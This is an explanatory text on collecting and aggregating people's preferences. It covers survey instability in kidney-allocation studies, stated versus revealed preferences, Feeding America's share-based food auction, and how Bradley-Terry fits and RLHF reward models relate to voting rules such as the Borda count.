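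Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The true gap is probably wider than six points, because the same-person models were each fitted to one session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. With so few answers per single-session model, some disagreement is inevitable. Even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88.6 per cent agreement between sessions.

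A larger study by much of the same group gives similar results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions of kidney comparisons. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Models of people who were unstable both in their answers and in their fitted weights made errors 16 percentage points more often than models of people who were stable in both. A planner that relies on individual models would therefore represent the waverers least accurately. (The study began with 1,410 participants, and those who kept coming back may differ from those who dropped out.)

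### What people say while they decide

Asking people to explain their choices can reveal why they waver, which the choices alone don't show. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined helping a hospital committee set rules for allocating kidneys. Each explained which facts should matter and then reasoned aloud about three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many participants had changed their answers.

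Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation. Six expressed doubt about their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit can't capture. The interviewers had explained that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and some participants then counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. Such a participant would ignore the difference between one and four years of waiting, but the difference between four and six might decide their choice. Under a model that gives every year the same weight, their answers could look careless even though they follow a consistent rule.

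Two people could also count the same fact for different reasons. Some participants considered a patient's drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. These two groups might decide differently about a patient who has since stopped drinking, but their earlier answers would look the same. A planner could distinguish them by asking for a reason after some of the comparisons, though asking people to explain a choice may lead them to invent a rule or change their minds. Twenty interviews also can't establish how common any of these ways of deciding are.

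### Room for "undecided"

Most surveys of this kind force respondents to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 comparisons between patients who needed a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers.

| Way of counting | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Share for the more popular patient |
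|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers discarded | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, half a vote to each patient | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin answers reproduces the result of the forced choice. If the two groups were alike, and those who chose a patient would have chosen the same one when forced to choose, about 71 per cent of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Apparently, many undecided people leaned towards one patient but didn't think that slight preference should decide who got a kidney.

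Forcing participants to choose between two options can distort a planner's objective. In one comparison, two patients who needed an organ differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to pick one, participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but when they could toss a coin instead, most preferred to do that. A planner who saw only the forced choices could conclude that one drink a week should decide who gets the organ.

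People can be undecided between two options for reasons other than finding them about equally good. In a second study, with 132 people in each group and 40 comparisons per person, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for indecision. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best predicted by a model in which they tossed it when the patients' scores were close, and 22 by one in which they tossed it when both patients seemed deserving. These individual classifications are uncertain because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, but no one explanation fitted everybody. A survey could ask people who answer "undecided" whether they find the options equal, lack information or don't want to be the one who decides.

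### Noise or a view still forming

A respondent who changes her answer may have a settled view and have slipped, in which case repeating the question helps. If she gives her settled answer 86 per cent of the time and her slips are independent, the majority of three answers will match her view about 95 per cent of the time. In a large group, slips can reduce a lead without changing the winner. If 60 per cent prefer A to B and everyone slips 14 per cent of the time, the survey will show about 57 per cent for A.

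This reassurance fails when one side's supporters answer by mistake more often than the other's. Suppose that 52 per cent of people prefer A but mistakenly choose B in a fifth of their answers, while B's supporters mistakenly choose A in only 6 per cent of theirs. The survey will show about 44 per cent for A, and asking more people won't correct the error. Repeating the question to the same people would help, because the planner could estimate how often each side makes mistakes.

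Averaging is a mistake if people are still working out what they think, because it combines views they have abandoned with ones they now hold. The planner should instead give later answers more weight, or treat the early comparisons as practice and discard them. Someone who answers A three times and then B three times seems to have changed her mind, while someone who alternates between A and B seems to be guessing. Both score 50 per cent, so the stability score can't distinguish them. A planner could keep the order of the answers and repeat a hard pair both within a session and a week later. Slips should appear at either interval, while a change of view is more likely after a week.

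Some evidence supports both readings. The wavering over close pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study looks like noise or indifference, while the four interviewees who changed their opinions seem to have been still forming a view. In the study of 404 people, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The participants with the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices don't show which. The planner should prefer the early answers if they were getting tired, and the late ones if they had worked out what mattered.

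Deliberation is most useful when people are still forming their views. Participants could hear from patients and doctors, discuss the pairs they found hard to compare, and then answer again. The planner should also keep the earlier answers, because discussion may produce agreement without improving people's reasons. If inconsistent answers are mostly careless mistakes, an evening of discussion would achieve little more than asking the questions again.

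An "undecided" option is useful whether or not respondents have settled views, but its meaning differs. Someone with a settled view may choose it because she considers the options equal and would accept a coin toss. If she is still making up her mind, her choice is a reason to give her more information and ask again later. Boerstler and colleagues add that even when the person deciding is indifferent, the patients are not. They think a single survey may be enough where 80 to 90 per cent stability is acceptable. For matters as grave as kidney allocation, however, they advise against basing policy on studies that never checked whether people's answers change.

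## Comparing what people say with what they do

Someone who gives the same answer every time may still act differently when the choice is real. Suppose a volunteer at the food charity says in a survey that she would send food to pantry B rather than pantry A, even though the drive is ten minutes longer, because the poverty rate in B's district is 20 percentage points higher. The charity's log shows that she accepted 18 of 20 requests to drive to A but only 2 of 10 to B. A planner would therefore favour B if it fitted its weights to her survey answers, but A if it fitted them to the log.

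### What each kind of evidence measures

A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. It can express a principle she has thought about and cover cases that have never come up. But she gives up nothing by answering. She may want to seem generous, or she may answer strategically, for instance by ranking a strong rival to her favorite option last if she expects the planner to use the Borda count. Economists call the error that arises when nothing is at stake "hypothetical bias". *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) mentions two familiar examples: people misreport what they would pay for public goods, and surveys overpredict turnout at elections.

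A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone does when the choice has consequences. Consequences give people a reason to pay attention, but their values are only one influence on what they do. The volunteer may drive to A out of habit, or she may not know that B's district is poorer. If six of the ten requests for B came when she had to collect her children, she accepted two of the four trips she could have made, or 50 per cent rather than 20. The log also depends on which trips the charity offered her. If nobody asked her to drive to C, it contains no evidence about her preference for C.

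### Testing answers against real choices

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with facts about each applicant, such as age, education and country of origin, and voted in secret. Hainmueller and colleagues compared the results with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, who judged invented applicants described by seven similar features. Because the researchers knew what the leaflets contained, they could estimate how much each feature had mattered in the real votes, which few records of past decisions allow.

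Applicants' origin affected the votes most. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than otherwise similar Dutch applicants, while a high level of education reduced rejections by about 3 points. The table shows each survey format's error, in percentage points, in reproducing 21 such effects.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
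|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one (university students and staff) | 7 | 28 | not possible |

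Choosing one of two applicants is a pairwise comparison. In the main sample, this format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants well, but it overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet, but responses to it showed no statistically detectable penalty for origin.

Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people who saw one applicant at a time paid less attention and accepted everybody, which would shrink every measured effect. If a feature changes the decisions of attentive respondents by 40 points, the measured effect will be about 18 points when 56 per cent of respondents accept everyone, and about 11 when 72 per cent do. Some of those people may sincerely have thought that every applicant qualified, but the researchers assigned the formats at random, so it is hard to see why one format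 would have more of them than another.

The answers from students and university staff showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. These respondents may have hidden a prejudice, or they may have had different views from the people who voted in the referendums. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows how these respondents would have voted. A planner therefore shouldn't check one group's answers against another group's behaviour.

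Even the best format badly underestimated how many applicants voters would turn down, implying 21 per cent when they rejected 37 per cent. That error would matter a great deal to a charity that needed to know how many drivers would accept a long trip, but it matters less for a planner that only ranks alternatives, since adding the same number of points to every score leaves the order unchanged.

The Swiss ballots were secret, so the study compares groups and can't show whether any one person's answers matched her votes. Virtual democracy depends on models of individual people, so an experiment at Ghent University is more relevant. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room where an electroshock machine was wired to two cages. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give a painful shock to five mice in one cage,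 unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other. The machine didn't actually shock any mice. Another 83 students only read about this situation and said whether they would press the button.

Thirty-four per cent of the students who imagined the choice said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, but only 16 per cent of those who faced it did so. People were more willing to sacrifice one mouse for five when they faced the choice than when they imagined it. Bostyn et al. suggest that people may answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous, or may misjudge situations they have never experienced.

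All the students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Among those who imagined the mice, each extra point of approval on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. Among those who faced the cages, it multiplied them by 1.35, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Bostyn et al. conclude that answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict behaviour. That conclusion is too strong, because the two figures are also statistically indistinguishable from each other (z is about 0.9). In addition, many students in the real version doubted the consequences. On average they were 55 per cent sure that the machine would give no shocks, though leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

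The ratings did predict how students felt about their real decision. Those who approved more strongly of sacrificing one to save several had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Bialek (2019) rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions. The experiment gives planners a reason to test individual models against a few real decisions before using them in a vote, but it doesn't show that such models are useless.

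Social media companies have the opposite problem, with plenty of behaviour to learn from but few survey answers. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets this program would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

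On average, they rated the program's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The program's selection was also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the users' political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site when the program chose their tweets. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of what people want to see, at least in politics. However, Milli and colleagues compared the users' answers with the program's predictions rather than with the users' actual clicks, so poor predictions could explain part of the gap.

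Milli and colleagues then used the answers to pick each user's ten favourites from the roughly 20 tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more of their own side. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, the test can't show what would happen on a whole platform. But people's partisanship probably won't disappear when a planner replaces clicks with survey answers.

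### When one person answers in two roles

A well-known study of self-driving cars looks like another case of people failing to live up to their principles. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, 259 people imagined travelling with someone else, such as a relative, and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would minimise deaths, even at its passengers' expense, and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers.

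Nobody bought a car in these surveys, so both figures are stated preferences. The study therefore shows a conflict between what people prefer as members of the public and what they prefer as customers, not a gap between what they say and what they do. Both answers can be sincere, just as a volunteer can think that food should go to poorer districts and still hope that someone else will drive it there. In another of the surveys, 267 people divided 100 points among ways of programming the car. They gave the program that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

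A planner writing a rule for every car needs to know what rule people would accept for everyone, including themselves, but to forecast sales it should ask them as customers. Bonnefon and colleagues found that the sales forecast can affect which rule is best. In a survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without a law requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one. As an invented example, suppose that a million self-driving cars would prevent 100 deaths a year if they protected their passengers and 102 if they minimised deaths. If the law halved sales from two million cars to one million, it would reduce the number of deaths prevented each year from 200 to 102. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes recorded at the start of a public debate may not last.

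### Bidding for food with artificial money

One way to learn what people need is to give them a limited budget to spend. Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, which pass it on to local pantries. Until 2005 it allocated the food through a queue. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, explains that a food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. When a load became available, the food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse it. The queue did what it was designed to do, since an area with 1 per cent more need received about 1 per cent more food by weight.

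But the queue treated a pound of potatoes the same as a pound of cereal. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when that food bank already had a warehouse full of them. Its records of who accepted what couldn't correct this, because a planner couldn't treat every acceptance as a sign of need. A food bank lost its place in the queue even if it refused a load, and it didn't know when the next offer would come. Altmann estimates in *Choice by Design* that this made food banks roughly three times as willing to accept a load as they are under the present system.

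Since July 2005, food banks have bid for truckloads of food with an artificial currency called shares. Feeding America gives each food bank a budget in proportion to need. Twice each weekday, the food banks submit secret bids, and the highest bidder for each load gets it and pays what it bid. For an unpopular load, a food bank can bid as low as −2,000 shares, so it earns shares by taking the food. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares according to need.

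The bids revealed differences that the queue had not taken into account. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. According to Prendergast, this was because food banks already had so much produce from other donors that a little more was worth almost nothing to them, not because they disliked it. Some food banks spent their shares on small amounts of popular food, while others, which probably had fewer donors of their own, bought cheap food in bulk. This second group received 66 per cent more of the cheaper foods than under the queue, and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones, partly because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent. Needs also changed from month to month, which a single survey would have missed.

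Estimates of the benefit vary widely. Altmann calculates that the change was equivalent to having 32.7 per cent more food, while an earlier version of the same work, *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design* (2023), put the figure at 17.1 per cent. Prendergast's estimate, in a talk abstract published by EAAMO, which researches fair access to resources, is close to 100 per cent. Altmann attributes only 36 per cent of the gain to letting food banks signal how much they want a load, and 48 per cent to offering many loads at once, so that food banks can compare them before choosing. A planner could offer people several options at a time without setting up a currency.

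Bids show strength of preference, which rankings don't, but only relative to a budget. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of baby formula to a New York food bank that bid 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. The higher bid doesn't prove that babies in New York needed the formula more. Feeding America makes the bids comparable by deciding how many shares each area deserves, a moral judgement that can't be derived from the bids. The bids also come from managers, who may not know what the families they serve would choose.

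The bids don't exactly match what a load is worth to a food bank either. Because winners pay what they bid, food banks have a reason to bid less. Prendergast argued for charging the winner only the second-highest bid, which would weaken this incentive, but other members of the design committee preferred the simpler rule. He adds that the system works partly because over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses one auction won't wait long for another chance. A local charity that places one perishable load at a time would struggle to offer such frequent chances.

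### Whether past decisions should define the objective

The main argument against learning an objective from past decisions is that it preserves past bias. A program fitted to the Swiss referendums would learn to reject Turkish applicants, although the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin. A program fitted to years of food deliveries would learn to favour wealthy districts if drivers had usually gone to the nearest pantry. Weights inferred from an existing organ policy would repeat that policy's mistakes. The planner may then present a description of people's past behaviour as what they want.

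But surveys don't necessarily remove the bias. In the Swiss study, the most accurate survey format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The planner therefore needs its list of forbidden features whether its data come from records or questionnaires.

The opposing argument is that surveys alone favor people who express ideals they don't have to act on. People can endorse long drives to poor districts without making any themselves, and the planner will then adopt a rule that drivers refuse to carry out. The food spoils, and the poor districts are no better off. Someone who gives a modest answer because they have considered the time and effort of driving also has less influence than someone who gives a generous answer and never drives.

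Both arguments have force, but they apply to different questions. Past behaviour is the best evidence on questions of fact, such as how many drivers will accept a 15-minute trip, but a driver's habits are weak evidence on questions of value, such as how much extra driving a poorer district deserves. The planner can use the log to work out which plans are feasible and people's considered answers to choose among them. The log can also be evidence about values, however. If the volunteer has time to drive to B, knows that it is poorer and still declines month after month, she may care less about poverty than she thinks.

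### Procedures for using both

**Consequential questions.** The planner can attach a real outcome to some of the answers. For example, the charity could tell each volunteer that next week it will pick one of her pairwise comparisons at random, send a real load to the pantry she chose and ask her to drive it there. Since the answer would decide only between those two pantries, she couldn't gain by choosing the one she liked less. This tests what she wants when she has to do the driving. To learn what she thinks is fair for everyone, the charity could instead assign the trip to a volunteer chosen at random, possibly her. The method suits small decisions that come up often, but a hospital shouldn't use a randomly chosen survey answer to decide who gets a kidney.

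**Checks against records.** Where the planner has a record of past decisions, it can put similar cases to people and compare the results:

1. Choose past decisions for which the record shows what options people had and what they knew about them.
2. Leave out decisions in which only one option was practical, such as trips that clashed with collecting the children.
3. Describe the remaining cases in a survey, using the same facts, and give it to the same people or to a random sample from the same population.
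4. Compare the weight of each feature separately from the overall rate of acceptance.

The last step would have shown that the Swiss survey's estimates for individual features were accurate but its forecast of total rejections was poor. This step also needs plenty of data. Once the planner leaves out the six trips that the volunteer couldn't make, only four requests for B remain, far too few to estimate anything about her. The planner would have to combine the records of many volunteers or wait for more data.

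**Asking people to judge the disagreement.** If a person's answers and actions still differ, the planner can show her both and ask which it should follow. A disagreement may also appear between two models of the same person, as it did for a dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue. Her explanation matters because different reasons call for different changes:

| The volunteer's explanation | What the charity could do |
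|---|---|
| She couldn't make those trips | Keep her stated weights and offer the trips at other times |
| She didn't know that B's district was poorer | Show the poverty rate with each request |
| The drive was harder than she had expected | Ask her the survey questions again |
| B should get the food, but someone else should drive | Keep her stated weights and look for other drivers |

Her explanation is itself a stated preference, and people may invent excuses when confronted with a gap between what they say and what they do, so the charity should ask in private and make clear that either answer is acceptable. It can also test some explanations afterwards. For example, if she says she didn't know about the poverty rate, the charity can include the figure in every request. If she still declines trips to B, ignorance wasn't the main reason.

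## Fitting a model to the answers

The survey records which pantry each person chose from each pair they saw. The planner still has to predict how each person would choose between pantries they never compared, and no fixed rule exactly fits people who contradict themselves on hard pairs. Most projects in this field therefore use a random utility model, in which a choice depends partly on the features of the alternatives and partly on chance.

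### From a score to a probability

*Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026) applies such a model to the food charity. The model calculates each pantry's average score for a given volunteer from her weights and the pantry's features. Each time she compares two pantries, a separate random error moves each score up or down, and she picks the pantry whose score is then higher.

Suppose her weights are −0.05 per minute of travel and 0.03 per percentage point of poverty. Pantry A is now 10 minutes away in a district with 10 per cent poverty, and B is 30 minutes away in a district with 50 per cent.

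- A: −0.05 × 10 + 0.03 × 10 = −0.2
- B: −0.05 × 30 + 0.03 × 50 = 0

B leads by 0.2, so without any error she would always choose B. How often chance reverses the order depends on how the errors are distributed. The Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes a normal distribution. If each pantry's error has a variance of 1/2, the difference between two errors has a variance of 1, and

P(B over A) = Φ(score of B − score of A) = Φ(0.2) ≈ 0.58,

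where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different bell curve for the difference, which leads to a simpler formula:

P(B over A) = e^(score of B) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

The choice between the two formulas matters little in practice. Dividing the Bradley–Terry weights by about 1.6 and putting them into the Thurstone–Mosteller formula gives almost the same probabilities.

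The size of the weights matters here, although it didn't affect the rankings in the earlier example. If both weights were ten times as large, B would lead by 2, and the Bradley–Terry probability would rise to 0.88. Large fitted weights therefore mean that a person answers consistently, but not necessarily that she cares a great deal about the outcome, since someone can follow a simple rule without much feeling.

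### Finding and testing the weights

The planner infers the weights from the answers by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that would have made those answers most probable. Suppose the volunteer chose B over A, and then chose A over a pantry 40 minutes away in a district that also has 50 per cent poverty. The table compares two possible sets of weights under the Bradley–Terry model.

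| Weight per minute | Weight per point of poverty | Probability of choosing B over A | Probability of choosing A over the 40-minute pantry | Probability of both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

A poverty weight of 0.03 fits the two answers better than a weight of 0.05. A computer can compare weights in the same way using all the answers at once. It usually does so by calculating a loss, which is the sum of log(1 + e^(−lead)) over all the answers, where the lead is the chosen pantry's score minus the rejected pantry's score. The weights that minimize this loss also maximize the likelihood of the answers.

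With only two answers, no finite weights fit best. Multiplying the better weights by ten raises the two probabilities to 0.88 and 0.95, and multiplying them by a hundred brings both even closer to 1. The planner can add a penalty for large weights so that the best weights are finite.

The next step is to test whether the weights predict new answers. The planner might fit them to 80 of a volunteer's 100 answers and predict the other 20. Testing on the same 80 would overstate the model's accuracy, because a model with enough features can fit a person's mistakes as well as her views. The accuracy estimate for one person is still rough. If the model gets 18 of the 20 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

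Even a model with a well-measured accuracy of 90 per cent can fail to pick a person's first choice. Ten pantries form 45 pairs. If a model ranks a volunteer's favourite pantry fifth and puts all the others in the right order, it gets only four pairs wrong and scores 91 per cent, but it never picks her favourite.

A veto can disappear in the same way. Suppose a volunteer would never send frozen food to a pantry without a freezer, and this settles one comparison in 20. A model that ignores freezers could get all of those comparisons wrong and still be right 90 per cent of the time overall, if it gets 95 per cent of the others right. Another volunteer may be equally happy with any drive up to 30 minutes but refuse longer ones. If every trip in the survey takes less than 30 minutes, the model will give driving time no weight for her. It will pass a test made up of similar trips and may then assign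 her a 90-minute drive.

The planner can guard against this by writing test questions for rare cases and reporting accuracy on them separately. It should also check how often the model's top choice matches the person's. A threshold, such as whether the trip takes more than 30 minutes, can be added to the score as a feature. For a true veto, the planner should remove the unsuitable pantries before scoring the rest, because a high enough poverty rate could outweigh even a large penalty for having no freezer.

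### What a pooled model learns

A pooled model uses one set of weights for everyone, so it may not describe people who disagree, however many answers they give. It is still appealing when each volunteer has answered only a few questions. An individual model usually improves with more answers from the same person. A hierarchical model is a compromise that pulls each person's weights towards the group's average unless her answers give strong evidence that she differs.

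Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled model learns in that case. They assume that the planner has unlimited answers, asks about every pair equally often and lets the model give each alternative any score. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit scores one alternative above another exactly when its average win rate is higher. The average win rate is the share of comparisons that an alternative wins, averaged over its rivals, and it ranks alternatives in the same order as the Borda count. A planner that pools its data is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

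For example, three of the original five voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C in 60 per cent of comparisons, so it averages 0.6. B beats A in 40 per cent and C in all of them, so it averages 0.7. C beats A in 40 per cent and never beats B, so it averages 0.2. B comes first, as it did under the Borda count, so a planner using the pooled model sends the food to B.

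The result follows from how the fit works. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the best-fitting scores satisfy this equation for every alternative:

actual average win rate = predicted average win rate + λ × score

Here λ is the strength of the penalty on large scores. An alternative with a higher score has a better predicted chance against each rival, so the right-hand side of the equation rises with the score. Ranking alternatives by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

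The equation concerns averages, so the predictions for individual pairs can be far off. Without a penalty, the best-fitting scores for the five voters are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the pooled model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model correctly predicts A's average share, 60 per cent, but predicts the wrong majority between A and B. No set of scores could reproduce all three actual shares, because everyone prefers B to C. B would therefore need a higher score than C, and so would have to do better against A than C does, but it does not.

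The outcome also depends on how often the planner asks about each pair. If it asks about A and B exactly twice as often as about each of the other pairs, their fitted scores are equal. If it asks about them more often than that, A comes first and the food goes to a different pantry, even though the five voters' preferences haven't changed. This is a particular risk with adaptive questioning, which concentrates on close pairs. A planner that pools adaptive answers should weight them so that each pair counts equally.

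### Language models trained on pooled comparisons

Chatbot developers use the same fit on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each answer, to everyone's choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model has no input for who made each choice, so it combines conflicting preferences roughly as a Borda count would. It therefore shares that rule's faults, including that it can pass over a Condorcet winner, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes.

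Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grants, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points (−0.8 + 2), but answers that mention them lose 80 per cent of the comparisons, so training on those comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always safer, because a small group with extreme views could then dominate.

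Disagreement in the data can also arise when people judge answers by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had compared half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 per cent of these prompts. The figure was 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

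Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and mark down answers with a wide range, because the data conflict on those. The better version reduced the 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2 per cent to 66.2 per cent. These figures describe how the reward models score existing answers, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently. A food charity could use the same idea to flag loads that its volunteers and pantry staff disagree about.

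### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda result applies when the model can give every alternative any score it likes. A planner that wants to score new pantries has to calculate the scores from features, and this restriction can make the results worse. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested such fits against two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** the fitted scores must respect every unanimous preference, as Arrow also required.
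- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the fit must return that ranking.

The Borda count meets the Pareto requirement but can violate majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that a fit with linear scores can violate both. Their theorem covers any method that minimises a convex loss, as long as the loss never falls when the model makes a worse mistake and a correct prediction can have a lower loss than a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but report that the theorem still holds after correcting it.

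Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one voter to explain how a fitted model can disagree with every voter. Applied to pantries, suppose the voter gives nearness a weight of 0.1 and need a weight of 1.

| Pantry | Nearness | Need | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

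She ranks P over Q over R. If the total size of the weights is limited, the fit has to divide it between the two features. P differs from the other pantries almost entirely in nearness, and because these differences are large, weighting nearness reduces the loss most. The fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on nearness, and Q ends up just below R. With several voters, disagreement also limits the weights, because large weights give very low probabilities to the answers of everyone on the losing side.

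Both requirements can still fail with more flexible formulas. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial scores of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. The Pareto requirement can also fail for small neural networks. For linear scores, they prove that the Pareto requirement holds in an idealised case, where the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and always by the same distance, but majority consistency can fail even then. A planner can't arrange this case exactly but can avoid a questionnaire in which nearly all the pairs differ in driving time.

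Ge and colleagues propose a voting procedure instead. It fills the ranking from the top, giving priority to alternatives that win the most one-on-one majority votes. It skips an alternative if no set of weights could place it there without overruling a unanimous preference. The procedure satisfies both requirements as long as each voter's ranking can be reproduced by some set of weights. This may not be possible for a volunteer whose preferences involve a threshold.

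Nasipuri and colleagues drop that condition. They choose weights that break as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible, and on one real dataset their method produced 16.12 per cent fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The theorems prove only that bad cases exist. Unanimous preferences become rare as the number of voters grows, so the Pareto failure is a greater worry for a charity with a few dozen participants than for one that surveys a whole city. A planner can check for it by listing the pairs on which everyone agreed and seeing whether the fitted weights reverse any.

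### Near-duplicates and lost welfare

A pooled fit is also sensitive to how many similar alternatives the survey contains. Suppose a fourth pantry opens next door to A and is slightly worse, so all five voters rank it just behind A. A's average win rate rises from 0.6 to 0.73 because A beats the new pantry on every ballot, while B's falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The pooled model now ranks A above B, although no voter has changed their ranking of the two.

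Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that the usual penalised fit has this weakness. They call a method robust if, for any chosen limit, adding an alternative similar enough to an existing one changes the fitted scores by less than that limit. They prove that a weighted fit is robust, provided that people's own scores for similar alternatives are also similar. Each alternative's weight is the share of all possible alternatives that lie closer to it than to any other in the survey. Near-duplicates split the weight that one of them would have alone, so adding a copy hardly changes their combined weight.

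Procaccia and colleagues illustrated this with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave its highest average score to romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the standard fit gave its highest average score to art, while the weighted fit's scores barely changed. Because the researchers created the imbalance deliberately, the test doesn't show how often duplicates distort a fit in real data.

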